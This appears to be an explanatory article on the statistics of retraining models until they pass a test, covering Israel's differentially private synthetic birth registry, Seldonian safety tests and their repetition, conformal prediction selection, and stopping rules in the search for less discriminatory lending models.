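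Their comparison leaves out another effect of tuning, since both sets of models used settings chosen for accuracy. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) reports that settings which improve accuracy at a fixed ε, such as larger batches, higher learning rates and more steps, also tend to increase the leakage that attacks can measure. This would happen even if the developer tuned on unrelated data. The guarantee still holds, because ε is only an upper limit on leakage and two models with the same ε can leak different amounts. But a developer who tunes for accuracy alone may move closer to that limit. The paper recommends that, where the privacy risks are well defined, developers set limits on both ε and measured leakage and tune only within them.

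## Israel's birth records: retraining until the output met quality criteria

In February 2024, Israel's Ministry of Health published a dataset describing 165,915 births from 2014. The publishers produced it using the threshold version of private selection. They trained a model privately, generated records from it, tested the records against quality criteria, and were prepared to start again until a dataset passed. Shlomi Hod and Ran Canetti, who designed the release with people inside and outside the ministry, describe it in *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (2024). Their stated guarantee of ε = 9.98 with δ = 0 covers the whole procedure, including any failed attempts.

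The published records are synthetic rows generated by a statistical model of the registry, so none belongs to a particular mother or newborn. According to GovTech Singapore's *Real-World Deployments*, a government guide that uses the release as a case study, the data covers only single births (no twins) and has six fields. Medical researchers can already apply to use the real records in a monitored environment. The synthetic version is for everyone else, including other researchers, government agencies and journalists.

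A talk abstract by Hod and Canetti (2023), *Designing the Pilot Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births*, lists four requirements. The data had to be a table of individual records, support accurate statistical analysis, and resemble the original record by record. It also had to protect privacy, both by a rigorous standard and in the way the stakeholders themselves understood privacy. (The abstract dates the release to July 2023, but the later paper and the Singapore guide both give February 2024.)

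### One attempt, step by step

Each attempt goes through the same steps:

1. Draw a configuration at random from a list. The configuration determines how to prepare the data and which settings to use for the model.
2. Train the model on the registry with differential privacy.
3. Generate a synthetic dataset from the model.
4. Remove every row that is unique within the synthetic dataset.
5. Compare what remains with the real data on each acceptance criterion, adding noise to each result.
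6. If the dataset meets every criterion, publish it. Otherwise discard it and return to step 1.

The model behind the published data was PrivBayes, which describes a table as a chain of small dependencies. Six fields with ten possible values each would have a million combinations, or about six for every birth in the registry. Noise would swamp counts that small. PrivBayes instead approximates the probability of a full record as a product,

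Pr(x₁, …, x₆) ≈ Pr(x₁ | parents of x₁) · … · Pr(x₆ | parents of x₆),

where the "parents" of a field are the few other fields used to predict it. Birth weight, for example, might depend on the length of the pregnancy and the newborn's sex. A table for one field and two parents has only 1,000 cells, with about 166 births in each on average, so the same noise does far less damage. The algorithm spends part of its privacy budget on choosing the parents and the rest on adding noise to the counts. Once it has done both, the publisher can generate as many records as it likes at no further cost to privacy.

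The publishers' framework also allows methods other than PrivBayes. Talwar mentions that a run could use DP-SGD to train a neural network that generates tables. However, DP-SGD needs a positive δ, so with even one such candidate on the list, the whole search would lose any guarantee with δ = 0.

Removing unique rows is post-processing, because it uses only the synthetic data. It is done to meet people's expectations, since a row that appears once looks like a real person even if the model invented it. GovTech Singapore calls this "face privacy" and warns that having no unique records is not a sufficient guarantee. For example, a file containing two copies of the real registry would have no unique rows but would expose everyone. Removing unique rows can also distort the data by deleting rare combinations, so it matters that the tests come afterwards and apply to the dataset the public will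 receive.

### The acceptance criteria

The criteria cover several uses of the data. Some compare tables of counts, such as the share of births in each combination of two or three fields. Others compare averages, or check that a regression (a fitted equation that predicts one field from others) gives similar results on the synthetic and real data. Another compares individual records, because synthetic data can match every published average and still contain implausible births, such as a very early one with a very high weight.

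Each of these tests uses the real registry, so the result can leak information even if the model doesn't. Suppose a synthetic dataset barely passes, and changing one mother's record would make it fail. With exact tests, the publisher could release that dataset if the registry held her true record, but never if it held the changed one. Anyone who saw the dataset and knew all the other records could then rule out the changed record with certainty, which no finite ε allows.

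Adding noise to each result solves the problem. The amount of noise depends on the result's sensitivity, the most that one person's record can change it. When δ is zero, the usual choice is Laplace noise with a scale equal to the sensitivity divided by the ε allotted to the test.

For tables, this requires very little noise. If the test uses the largest error in any cell, measured as a share of all births, replacing one record changes the result by at most 1/165,915. With an ε of 0.1, the noise is typically about 0.006 percentage points. The publisher needs to add noise only once for the whole table, because the test uses only the largest error.

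Measures of record-level resemblance can have equally low sensitivity, even though such resemblance seems harder to reconcile with privacy. One measure is the largest number of synthetic records that can each be paired with a different real record close to it. Replacing one real record changes that number by at most one.

Sensitivity is harder to bound for averages. If weights range from 0.5 to 5.5 kilograms, replacing one birth in a group of 10,000 changes the group's average by at most half a gram, but in a group of 50 the change can reach 100 grams. The analyst can't use the group's actual size to set the bound, because the bound must hold for every possible dataset, including ones where the group is tiny. Regression has a similar problem, since one unusual record can change the fitted equation a lot when the data barely determine it.

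### How the budget adds up to 9.98

Hod and Canetti allot an ε of 4 to training and 0.99 to all the tests together. Both use the same records, so by composition the values add up to an ε of 4.99 for one attempt. Repeating until an attempt passes doubles this to 9.98, by the proof for Liu and Talwar's threshold algorithm.

The doubling costs exactly as much as one extra attempt would under plain addition. The table shows how much ε would be left for training each model if the publisher fixed the number of attempts in advance, kept the total at 9.98, and still spent 0.99 on tests each time:

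| Procedure | ε for training each model |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 8.99 |
| Two attempts | 4.00 |
| Five attempts | 1.01 |
| Ten attempts | 0.01 |
| Private selection, any number of attempts | 4.00 |

A single attempt at 8.99 would need less than half as much noise in the model, and would be the better choice if the publisher were confident that the first dataset would pass. If it failed, the publisher would have used the whole budget with nothing fit to release. According to GovTech Singapore, the team tested its approach on public data before using the medical records. Such testing helps narrow the list of configurations without using any of the budget, but it can't guarantee that a model of the Israeli registry will pass on the first attempt.

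The factor of two is also a worst case, and the privacy loss for this registry may have been well below it. In the proof, half of the loss comes from the possibility that changing one person's record changes the probability that an attempt passes. If that probability is at least one in ten both before and after the change, it can change by at most a factor of ten, so the total loss is at most 4.99 + ln 10, or about 7.3. If it is at least one half, the total is at most 5.7. The publisher can't state either number as a differential privacy guarantee, because the guarantee must also hold for datasets on which attempts almost never pass.

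The 0.99 also covers publishing the results of the quality checks. For each criterion, the paper gives the threshold, the measured result and the share of ε. The proof treats the dataset and its noisy results as one output, so publishing the winning attempt's results adds no privacy loss. Those results tend to make the dataset look slightly better than it is, because noise in that direction makes a dataset more likely to pass. The effect would be negligible with noise as small as in the table example, but it could matter for a criterion that needs more noise.

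### No limit on attempts

Hod and Canetti put no cap on the number of attempts, which avoids the privacy loss from giving up after a fixed number of failures. With Laplace noise on the tests, the search must eventually end, because the noise has no upper limit and even a poor dataset has some chance of passing. But the dataset that ends the search may have passed by luck. A dataset that missed a threshold by ten times the scale of the noise would pass that test about once in 44,000 attempts. Lucky passes are a minor concern when most attempts are good enough, but if none are, every released dataset passed by luck, as with the safety test whose developer could produce only bad models. The privacy guarantee is the same in both cases and gives no assurance about quality.

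In the table test with an ε of 0.1, a synthetic dataset that passed only because of noise would still be close to the threshold. One that missed the threshold by a tenth of a percentage point would pass about once in 30 million attempts. The noise is this small because the registry has 166,000 births. With 1,000 births, it would be about one percentage point.

The team ran everything in a secure environment and set the thresholds beforehand, which fits the general algorithm's conditions that failed attempts stay secret and thresholds stay fixed. The public code, *Synthflow*, can also run attempts in parallel. This doesn't affect the proof if the publisher numbers the attempts in advance and releases the passing dataset with the lowest number. Picking the best dataset from a batch instead would need its own analysis.

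### Errors found after the release

The paper also reports errors found after the ministry published the data, including a wrong sensitivity calculation for one of the acceptance criteria. The abstract in Hod and Canetti's February 2025 revision still gives the guarantee as ε = 9.98.

An error of this kind weakens the guarantee only if the sensitivity used was too low. If the true sensitivity is r times the value used, the noise is too small by the same factor, and a test with a nominal share of ε_c really uses r·ε_c. The total becomes

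2 · (4 + 0.99 + (r − 1)·ε_c).

If a test with a share of 0.1 had twice the sensitivity the team assumed, the total would rise from 9.98 to 10.18. With ten times the assumed sensitivity, it would rise to 11.78. Because each test has its own share, a mistake in one would not affect the training guarantee or the other tests. Overestimating a test's sensitivity would only have made that test noisier than necessary.

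Other mistakes could do far more harm. If a program sets up its columns by reading the smallest and largest birth weights directly from the private data, a single extreme record can change the output in a way that noise doesn't hide. Rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can also leave traces of the exact value in the noisy numbers. Either flaw can leave the procedure with no finite ε, however carefully the publisher has divided the budget. Hod and Canetti discuss the risk of implementation flaws, and others have since worked to reduce it. *dpmm* (Mahiou, Dizche and colleagues, 2025) presents new versions of PrivBayes and two similar models that address well-known vulnerabilities in differential privacy software and aim for an end-to-end guarantee.

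The team found a mistake in a sensitivity calculation, even though the table was small, with six fields, and specialists designed the release. This is a reason for some caution about all such guarantees. But because the paper sets out the whole procedure and its budget, an outsider can work out how a given error would change ε. That would be impossible if the team had retrained informally and reported only the ε of the last run.

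### What an ε of 9.98 means

One person's record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of up to about 21,600. For a single attempt with no selection, the factor would be 147, and doubling ε squares it. The table shows what this allows in the worst case. It considers an attacker who knows every other record and suspects some fact about the remaining one, and gives the highest confidence the attacker could reach after seeing the release:

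| Confidence before the release | ε = 1 | ε = 4.99 | ε = 9.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 99.3% | 99.995% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 13% | 96% |
| One in a million | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 2.1% |

Taken at face value, the bound of 9.98 rules out very little. An attacker with a weak suspicion could become almost certain, and only guesses that were very unlikely to begin with would stay unlikely. A mother who had two separate births in 2014 would have even less formal protection if both records were in the data, because the bound for the pair is 19.96.

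Hod and Canetti defend the choice of ε partly by arguing that it falls in the middle of the range used in practice. They compare it with the deployments in Damien Desfontaines's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, which collects those with publicly documented privacy parameters. The comparison shows that the ministry was not unusually lax, but it is weak evidence that the data is safe, because a value can be typical simply because everyone has found stricter ones inconvenient. Deployments also protect different units, such as a person, a device or one day of activity, and the same ε means different things for each. The Israeli guarantee also has δ = 0, which makes it stronger than one with the same ε and a positive δ.

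A better argument is that the attacker in the table is unrealistic. Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attaxonomy* that the standard guarantee protects against an attacker who knows all but one record and has unlimited outside knowledge. They argue that in many settings this attacker is far too strong to be a useful guide to real-world risk. Someone who had 165,914 of the birth records would already have most of what the ministry was trying to protect. A real attacker would probably know a few facts about one mother and have to learn the rest from synthetic rows that summarize thousands of births.

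That is a good reason to expect the actual leakage to be much smaller than the table allows, but the expectation rests on a judgement about attackers, not on the proof. In a June 2026 interview with SYNTHIA, a project on synthetic health data, Bogdan Kulynych and Jean Louis Raisaro discuss their work on this gap, which translates privacy parameters into the risks of re-identifying people, inferring facts about them and reconstructing their records.

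### Extending and copying the release

GovTech Singapore writes that the ministry plans further releases, with more fields and possibly other health registries. New fields for the same births would add to the privacy loss from the 2014 data. A second release about those families with the same privacy loss would bring the total to 19.96. Data from another year would mostly cover different newborns, although some mothers would be the same.

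The Singapore guide recommends the project as an example for other agencies. It describes the workflow as training a model, generating records, evaluating them and repeating until they meet the standard, with a total privacy budget (ε) of 9.98. This summary leaves out the noise in the tests and the doubling of ε for selection. An agency that followed it literally might train each model with an ε of 9.98. If it used another 0.99 for noisy tests, its real total would be 21.94. With exact tests, it would have no finite ε, even though every model it trained was private. Hod and Canetti could prove a guarantee for retraining until a dataset passed because they had designed the training, the tests and the stopping rule as one algorithm before running it on the registry.

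## Rerunning a training algorithm until it passes its built-in safety test

The Israeli publishers could retrain as often as they liked because their privacy proof covered the whole loop. Some training algorithms instead come with a proof, for a single run, that the returned model is safe. Such an algorithm trains a model, tests it, and returns it only if it passes. A user who gets no model can run the algorithm again, but the proof doesn't cover repeated runs.

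Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, called such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, where any value above zero is unacceptable, and a permitted failure probability α. An algorithm a that trains on data D must then satisfy

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − α.

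The probability is over the random draw of the dataset. If many users each collected their own data and ran the algorithm once with α = 5%, at most about 5% of them would get a model that violates the constraint. The algorithm may also return "No Solution Found", which counts as safe. This option works best when the user already has a system they can keep using after that result.

### One candidate and one test

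The basic algorithm has four steps. It splits the dataset into two parts, which UMass Amherst's tutorial *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* calls candidate data and safety data.

1. Split the dataset. Thomas and colleagues use 20% as candidate data and 80% as safety data.
2. Use the candidate data to choose one model that should perform well and is likely to pass the test.
3. Use the safety data to compute an upper confidence bound on the model's undesirable behaviour.
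4. Return the model if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The strictest version relies on Hoeffding's inequality. If each of m safety examples gives a value within a range of width b, the upper bound is

average + b · √( ln(1/α) / (2m) ).

The true average exceeds this bound with probability at most α, whatever distribution the data come from. For example, suppose the allowed error rate is 10%, and the user has 1,000 safety examples and sets α to 5%. The added margin is then 3.9 percentage points, so the model passes if it makes at most 61 errors on those examples.

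The guarantee holds even if step 2 produces a poor candidate, as long as that step doesn't use the safety data. A poor candidate only makes a refusal more likely. But the algorithm must test only one candidate. Thomas and colleagues warn that if it tested every model it could produce on the same data and returned the best of those that passed, its failure probability could be as high as α times the number of models. At α = 5%, this bound reaches 100% with 20 models, which makes the guarantee worthless.

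A test of the method used data from 43,303 Brazilian students to predict university grades from entrance exams. Three standard algorithms tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average prediction errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% confidence.

These versions replaced Hoeffding's inequality with Student's t-test, which gives a smaller margin but assumes that sample averages follow a normal distribution. With Hoeffding's inequality, the algorithm would probably never have returned a model. The safety data contained at most 17,300 pairs of one man and one woman, so if a prediction can be wrong by two grade points in either direction, the margin alone is at least 0.08, which is too large to pass the safety test.

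*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same design to language models. It splits the data, chooses a candidate, and returns it only if a high-confidence bound on the expected harmfulness of the candidate's responses is low enough.

### What ten tries can do

Suppose the user sets α to 5% and reruns the algorithm after every refusal, up to ten tries in all. In the worst case, every candidate is bad and each has a 5% chance of passing.

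If the user collects fresh safety data for every test, the results are independent, and the earlier formula gives a 40% chance that a bad model passes within ten tries (1 − 0.95^10). If the user reuses the same safety data, the chance can reach 50%. Each bad model passes on 5% of the safety datasets the user might have drawn. The chance that at least one of the ten passes is therefore 50% if no two models pass on the same dataset, and 5% if all ten pass on the same datasets. Independent tests fall in between because sometimes two or more models would have passed.

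The 50% bound holds however the tests are related, even if a user reshuffles the same data into new candidate and safety sets before each run. Each of the ten runs, considered alone, returns a bad model with probability at most 5%, and the probability that at least one of them does is at most the sum of those probabilities.

The bound requires that the user learn nothing from a refusal except that it happened. Suppose the user can also see whether a model narrowly missed or clearly failed, and chooses the next model accordingly. The first model is fixed, the second is one of two, the third is one of four, and so on. Over ten tries, the user could end up testing any of 1,023 models, depending on the data. Multiplying 1,023 by 5% gives more than 100%, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. A user who sees exact scores has even more ways to fit the next model to the safety data.

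### Why the increase is often smaller

The 40% and 50% figures assume that every candidate is bad. In the earlier example where only one run in ten was bad, the chance of shipping a bad model stays below 1% even with unlimited reruns on fresh data.

The test may also be much stricter than α suggests. In the example with 1,000 safety examples, a model whose true error rate is 10% has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of making 61 or fewer errors. With ten tries, the failure probability would still be less than 1 in 10,000, far below the permitted 5%. A t-test gives less such protection because its real error rate is usually closer to α.

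*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) studies repeated testing as new data arrive. Its algorithm, Daedalus, improves a policy (a rule for choosing actions) in rounds. In each round it proposes one candidate and tests whether the candidate performs at least as well as the original policy. Daedalus discards its test data whenever it adopts a new policy. A variant, Daedalus2, keeps the data, so later tests have more data to use, but the earlier test data have by then influenced which candidates the algorithm proposes.

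In tests on three simulated tasks with α = 5%, Daedalus2 wrongly passed a policy less than 0.6% of the time on the task of driving a car up a hill, and never on the tasks of navigating a small grid maze or choosing advertisements. These results held for all three kinds of confidence bound tested. However, the performance curves for the advertising task average only ten trials, so the absence of errors there is weak evidence.

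The guarantee for Daedalus also covers each round separately. Over k rounds, the chance of adopting at least one bad policy can be as high as kα. (The paper prints 2α for any number of rounds, which looks like a slip.)

### Choosing the narrowest prediction sets

The same problem arises in conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers, such as a range of house prices, that contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α. To guarantee this, a developer measures a trained model's errors on held-out cases and makes the sets just wide enough to cover slightly more than a share 1 − α of those cases.

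This guarantee is an average over new cases and possible held-out datasets, whereas a Seldonian algorithm guarantees that the returned model will satisfy its constraint with high probability. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) compares the two approaches. Bounds on an average are less conservative than high-probability bounds but permit occasional violations.

A developer with several models will usually prefer the one with the narrowest sets, since narrow sets are more informative. But a model's sets may be narrow because the held-out cases happened to suit it. Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets*, show how much coverage can be lost when a developer picks the smallest set for each new case. In one of their examples, each method independently returns either every possible answer or an empty set. If each returns the empty set 5% of the time, each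 has 95% coverage, but the smallest of ten sets is empty 40% of the time, the same figure as for ten safety tests on fresh data. In another example, exactly one method, chosen at random for each case, returns an empty set. With 20 methods, each again has 95% coverage, but the smallest set never contains the answer.

Ordinary models lose much less. Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, restate a theorem by Yang and Kuchibhotla for a developer who chooses among K models using n held-out cases. Coverage with the chosen model is at least

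1 − α − ( √(½ · ln(2K)) + 1/3 ) / √n + (1 − α)/n.

The loss grows very slowly with the number of models and shrinks as the held-out data grow. With 400 models, 500 held-out cases and a target of 90%, the theorem guarantees 80.5%.

Liang and colleagues tested that case on data about protein structure, repeating the experiment with 100 random draws of the data:

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
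|---|---|---|
| Narrowest sets, no correction | 88.1% | 13.56 |
| Separate data for selection and calibration | 90.2% | 14.44 |
| Selection that includes the new case | 89.9% | 14.18 |
| Stricter α, set using the theorem | 99.2% | 19.76 |

Without a correction, coverage fell 1.9 percentage points short, nearly five times the standard error. The best single model had an average width of 14.01, so the uncorrected sets were narrower than any one model could achieve without selection. Tightening α enough to satisfy the theorem restored the guarantee but made the sets about 40% wider than necessary.

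The method in the third row treats the new case like the held-out ones. For each possible answer, it adds the new case with that answer to the held-out data and repeats the selection. It keeps the answer if the answer fits the model selected this way. The new case then has the same influence on the selection as every other case, which restores the 90% guarantee without setting aside more data. The final set can combine ranges from several models that were close to being selected, which makes it slightly wider.

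### Keeping the error at 5% with ten candidates

Safety tests also have several repairs. Take ten candidates, 1,000 held-out examples, a maximum error rate of 10% and α = 5%. An exact binomial test is less wasteful than Hoeffding's inequality for counting errors. It passes a model that makes at most 84 errors, and a model with a true error rate of exactly 10% then passes 4.9% of the time. The table compares the options, including how often they pass a good model whose true error rate is 8%:

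| Procedure | Errors allowed | Chance that the 8% model passes its test | Bound on the chance of passing any bad model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test one model once | 84 of 1,000 | 70% | 5% |
| Test all ten, no correction | 84 of 1,000 | 70% | 50% |
| Divide α by ten | 75 of 1,000 | 30% | 5% |
| Test in a fixed order, stop at the first failure | 84 of 1,000 | 70%, if its turn comes | 5% |
| Choose on half the data, test once on the rest | 38 of 500 | 41% | 5% |

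Dividing an α of 5% equally among ten candidates gives each test an α of 0.5%. The chance of at least one false pass is then at most 5%, even if the ten individual chances add up in full. The divisor has to match the number of tests. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) shows that 50 independent tests at 1% each still give a 39.5% chance of at least one false pass. In the paper's experiment, ordinary tuning chose a setting that exceeded the permitted error rate considerably more often than the 10% allowed, while a corrected procedure stayed within that 10%.

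The 30% in the table is the chance that a single good model passes. If all ten candidates had an 8% error rate and made unrelated errors, at least one would pass 97% of the time. Dividing α is therefore a drawback mainly when few candidates are good or when they all make the same mistakes.

The 5% can also be split unequally. A user who doesn't know how many reruns will be necessary can test the first model at α = 2.5%, the second at 1.25%, and so on, halving α each time so that the total never exceeds 5%. By the tenth try, α is only about 0.005%, so a model has to be far better than the limit to pass.

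**Testing in a fixed order.** Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each setting of a model as a hypothesis to test and certify the settings that pass. If the developer fixes the order in advance and stops at the first failure, every test can use the full 5% error allowance. The procedure can certify a bad model only if it certifies the first bad one in the order, which happens at most 5% of the time.

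The order in which the developer tests the ten candidates affects the chance of finding one that passes. If the candidates differ in how heavily training penalized errors, the developer can start with the heaviest penalty. If only their random seeds differ, there is no reason to prefer any order, and the first model tested may fail because of an unlucky run even if the other nine are good. The developer must then stop, because the rule forbids trying another model after a failure.

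Learn then Test also lets the developer release any of the models it certifies. With probability at least 1 − α, all of them are within the limit, so the developer can pick the most accurate one, even when using the same data to compare them.

The developer can **keep a final test set** of 500 examples and use the first 500 in any way, including comparing hundreds of models and adjusting the training after looking at their errors. The developer then tests only the final choice on the reserved examples, and only once. The smaller test set makes it harder for a good model to pass, and if the model fails, no unused examples remain for testing another. But this is the only option in the table that protects a developer who has lost count of the attempts or used earlier scores to guide later attempts.

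*SNPL* (2025) describes data splitting and corrections for multiple tests as the standard approaches when a policymaker must choose among many candidate policies. Both often fail to approve good policies when the data are noisy, and the paper proposes learning and evaluating policies together instead.

### Testing again as data arrive

Farzaneh and Simeone also describe an adaptive version of Learn then Test for users who collect data gradually. An ordinary test is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance, so a user who checks after every batch and stops at the first pass has more than a 5% chance of passing a bad model.

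The adaptive version keeps a running score for each model. In the example with a 10% limit, the score could start at 1 and be multiplied by 0.8 after each error and by 1.022 after each correct answer. If a model's error rate is 10% or more, its score is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The user can therefore check the score after every example and stop as soon as it reaches 20. This typically takes about 310 examples for a model with a 5% error rate and about 1,260 for one with an 8% error rate.

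After a refusal, a user can collect more data and test the same model again without using any more of α. But a retrained model is a new candidate, so its score starts again from 1. With ten candidates, each score has to reach 200 instead of 20, which takes about 77% more examples.

### Limiting what the test data reveal

Differential privacy is another way to reuse test data. If no single test example has much influence on which model the developer chooses, the developer can't overfit much to the test set. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) introduced this approach, and *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) used it to build a reusable holdout called Thresholdout.

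The developer never sees the held-out data directly and asks Thresholdout for each model's accuracy. Thresholdout compares the accuracy on the training data with the accuracy on the held-out data, with some noise added to the comparison. If the two are close, it reports the training figure, which reveals little about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the held-out figure with noise and deducts one from a budget of B such answers. With n held-out examples and noise of scale σ, the whole exchange has a privacy loss bound of

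ε = 2B/(σn).

If the chosen model has a true error rate of 10%, an ε of 0.1 means that its error rate on the held-out data is at least 9% on average, however the developer used the answers. Without such a limit, enough tries could make the measured rate much lower.

This protection needs a lot of data. With 1,000 held-out examples and a budget of ten, an ε of 0.1 requires noise of about 20 percentage points, which makes the answers useless. Reducing the noise to one point takes 20,000 examples. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) proves confidence bounds for the answers, but at 95% confidence the margin is more than four times the threshold. For ten candidates and 1,000 examples, dividing α is far better. The reusable holdout better suits a developer with a large test set who expects to ask about thousands of models and rarely finds a large gap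 between training and held-out accuracy.

Hegazy and colleagues apply a related idea to prediction sets. They choose one of K sets at random, favouring small ones, but limit how much the sizes can affect the choice. If each set misses the true answer with probability at most α, and looking at the sizes multiplies the probability of choosing any set by at most e^η, then the chosen set misses with probability at most e^η·α. With ten sets and a factor of two, their method picks one of the five smallest, each with probability 20%. A developer who wants 95% coverage then has to build each set for 97.5%. Always choosing the smallest of the ten corresponds to a factor of ten, so each set needs 99.5% coverage, the same correction as dividing the allowed 5% error rate by ten.

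## Retraining with new random seeds to find a less discriminatory model

Rerunning a safety test too many times risks passing a bad model, but firms in lending, hiring and housing can also face legal risk if they don't retrain enough. Suppose a firm's model approves a smaller share of women than of men, and another training run would have produced an equally accurate model with a smaller gap. Some US legal scholars argue that the firm should have searched for that model.

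### Why equally accurate models can have different gaps

Accuracy counts errors regardless of whom they affect. Suppose a lender tests two models on 500 men and 500 women, and 250 people in each group would repay a loan. Both models make 100 errors, so both are 90% accurate. The first wrongly approves 50 men and wrongly rejects 50 women, so it approves 60% of the men and 40% of the women. The second wrongly approves 25 people and wrongly rejects 25 in each group, so it approves 50% of each group. The gap in approval rates is 20 percentage points for the first model and zero for the second.

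Ordinary training does not favor the less discriminatory of two models that make a similar number of errors. A different seed or a slightly different sample of training data can shift errors from one group to the other while leaving their total about the same.

### The argument for a duty to search

US law uses the term "disparate impact" for a practice that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, describe the usual test in three steps:

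1. The plaintiff shows that the practice has a disparate impact.
2. The firm can defend the practice by showing a legitimate business reason for it.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that an alternative would serve the same purpose with less disparate impact.

They argue that firms should be responsible for searching for alternatives. Plaintiffs often lack the data and technical resources to train a competing model, whereas developers already compare many models for accuracy and could compare gaps at the same time. A firm also cannot easily call a gap necessary if a reasonable search would have found an equally accurate model with a smaller one. Their main practical example is Upstart, an online lender that uses machine learning. Even a fairly limited search by an independent monitor found models with smaller gaps and comparable performance.

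One objection to such a search is that it has no natural end, because the next run might always be better. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) proved in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that finding the least discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general, even for a firm that knows everything about the population. Such a firm could efficiently find a model close to the best one, but real firms have only a sample of the population.

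### The legal position in December 2026

Federal agencies have recently moved away from disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had called on lenders to search for less discriminatory models. Its new rule, in effect since July 21, 2026, states that the federal law against credit discrimination does not provide for disparate impact liability (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on October 29 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

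In housing, the Supreme Court affirmed in 2015 that plaintiffs can bring disparate impact claims, according to NLIHC, a housing advocacy group. The federal housing department, HUD (2026), proposed in January to remove its own disparate impact regulations and leave the question to the courts. The removal was still a proposal when HUD issued a further notice in August. In employment, Congress wrote the disparate impact test into the statute in 1991, so an agency cannot remove it by changing its rules.

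Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* warns that lenders also remain exposed to liability under many state laws. Fourteen state attorneys general announced on September 17 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Federal regulators are now less likely to demand a search for a less discriminatory model, but a firm may still need to show a court or a state that it searched thoroughly enough.

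### A rule for when to stop

In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) treat the search as an optimal stopping problem, in which each new training run uses resources and someone must decide when another is no longer worth them. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and they revised it in May 2026.

The firm first settles on a randomized training procedure and a minimum accuracy, and discards any model that falls short. It also decides how small an expected improvement would still justify another run. If a run costs $1,000 and the firm values each percentage point of the gap at $10,000, the smallest worthwhile gain is 0.1 points. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

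1. Train a new model and measure its gap on data left out of its training.
2. Record u, the smallest gap among the t models so far.
3. Calculate an upper bound p on the chance that the next model will have a smaller gap than u.
4. If u · p is below the smallest worthwhile gain, stop and return the model with gap u. Otherwise return to step 1.

The product u · p limits the expected gain because a gap can't shrink by more than its own size. For two or more models, the bound in step 3 is

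p = 1 − ( (t − 1)/α + 1 )^(−1/(t−1)),

where α is the permitted chance that the bound is ever wrong.

If the firm planned a single check after 60 models, a bound of 4.9% would be enough, because there is only a 5% chance that all 60 would miss the best 4.9% of possible models. Checking after every model requires a looser bound, as it does for safety tests. At 60 models and α = 5%, the formula gives a bound of 11.3%.

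The formula can be derived with running scores like those in the adaptive version of Learn then Test. Each value of q has a score that starts at 1. The score is divided by 1 − q whenever a run misses the best share q of all possible models, and set to zero when a run hits it. As in that test, the average of these scores over all values of q has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Setting the average equal to 20 and solving gives p.

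The table shows the bound for α = 5% and a best gap of 10 points. The second column gives the average chance that a new model beats all the earlier ones, which is 1/(t + 1) if ties are impossible.

| Models trained | Average chance that the next is better | Upper bound p | Upper bound on the expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 44% | 4.4 points |
| 60 | 1.6% | 11% | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 1.0% | 7.4% | 0.74 points |
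| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.10 points |

The firm doesn't have to fix the smallest worthwhile gain in advance, since the bound is valid whenever the firm stops retraining, and a court could apply its own standard afterwards. If a lender stopped after ten models with a best gap of 10 points, the method would rule out only expected gains above 4.4 points, and a court might find that guarantee too weak.

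Extra assumptions can shorten the search. If models with very small gaps are at least as rare as those with slightly larger ones, the average improvement is at most half of u. When the best gap is 10 points and the smallest worthwhile gain is 0.5 points, this bound reduces the search from 158 models to 70.

The models must be independent draws from one procedure, so the method doesn't cover a developer who adjusts each run in light of earlier results. Measurement error requires another assumption. Because the firm picks the smallest measured gap, the winner's true gap is usually larger than its measured one. The theorem assumes that this difference does not shrink, on average, as the search continues. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, which looks like a slip, because its text describes this direction and the theorem needs it.)

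### Results on credit, employment and mortgage data

Hays and colleagues tested the method on data about incomes, employment in Alabama and mortgages in New York, using three common types of model. They treated each dataset as a whole population and drew 3,000 people from it as the firm's data. They then trained 5,000 models on different splits of those data, and repeated this with 45 separate draws. Because they had data on the whole population, they could calculate the true expected gain from one more model and compare it with the bound.

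The gap between white and other applicants often varied by about 20 points from the best model to the worst, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than five points. After about 60 models, the true expected gain from training another had fallen to hundredths of a percentage point in every case, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than ten.

The algorithm would not necessarily stop at 60 models, because it runs without access to the true gain. Hays and colleagues report that it generally trained tens of models more than necessary, and did worse on the mortgage data and with logistic regression, a simple model that weighs and adds up an applicant's features. The excess also depends on how small a gain the firm wants to rule out. With a best gap of 10 points, the firm would need more than 2,000 models to show that the expected gain is below 0.05 points.

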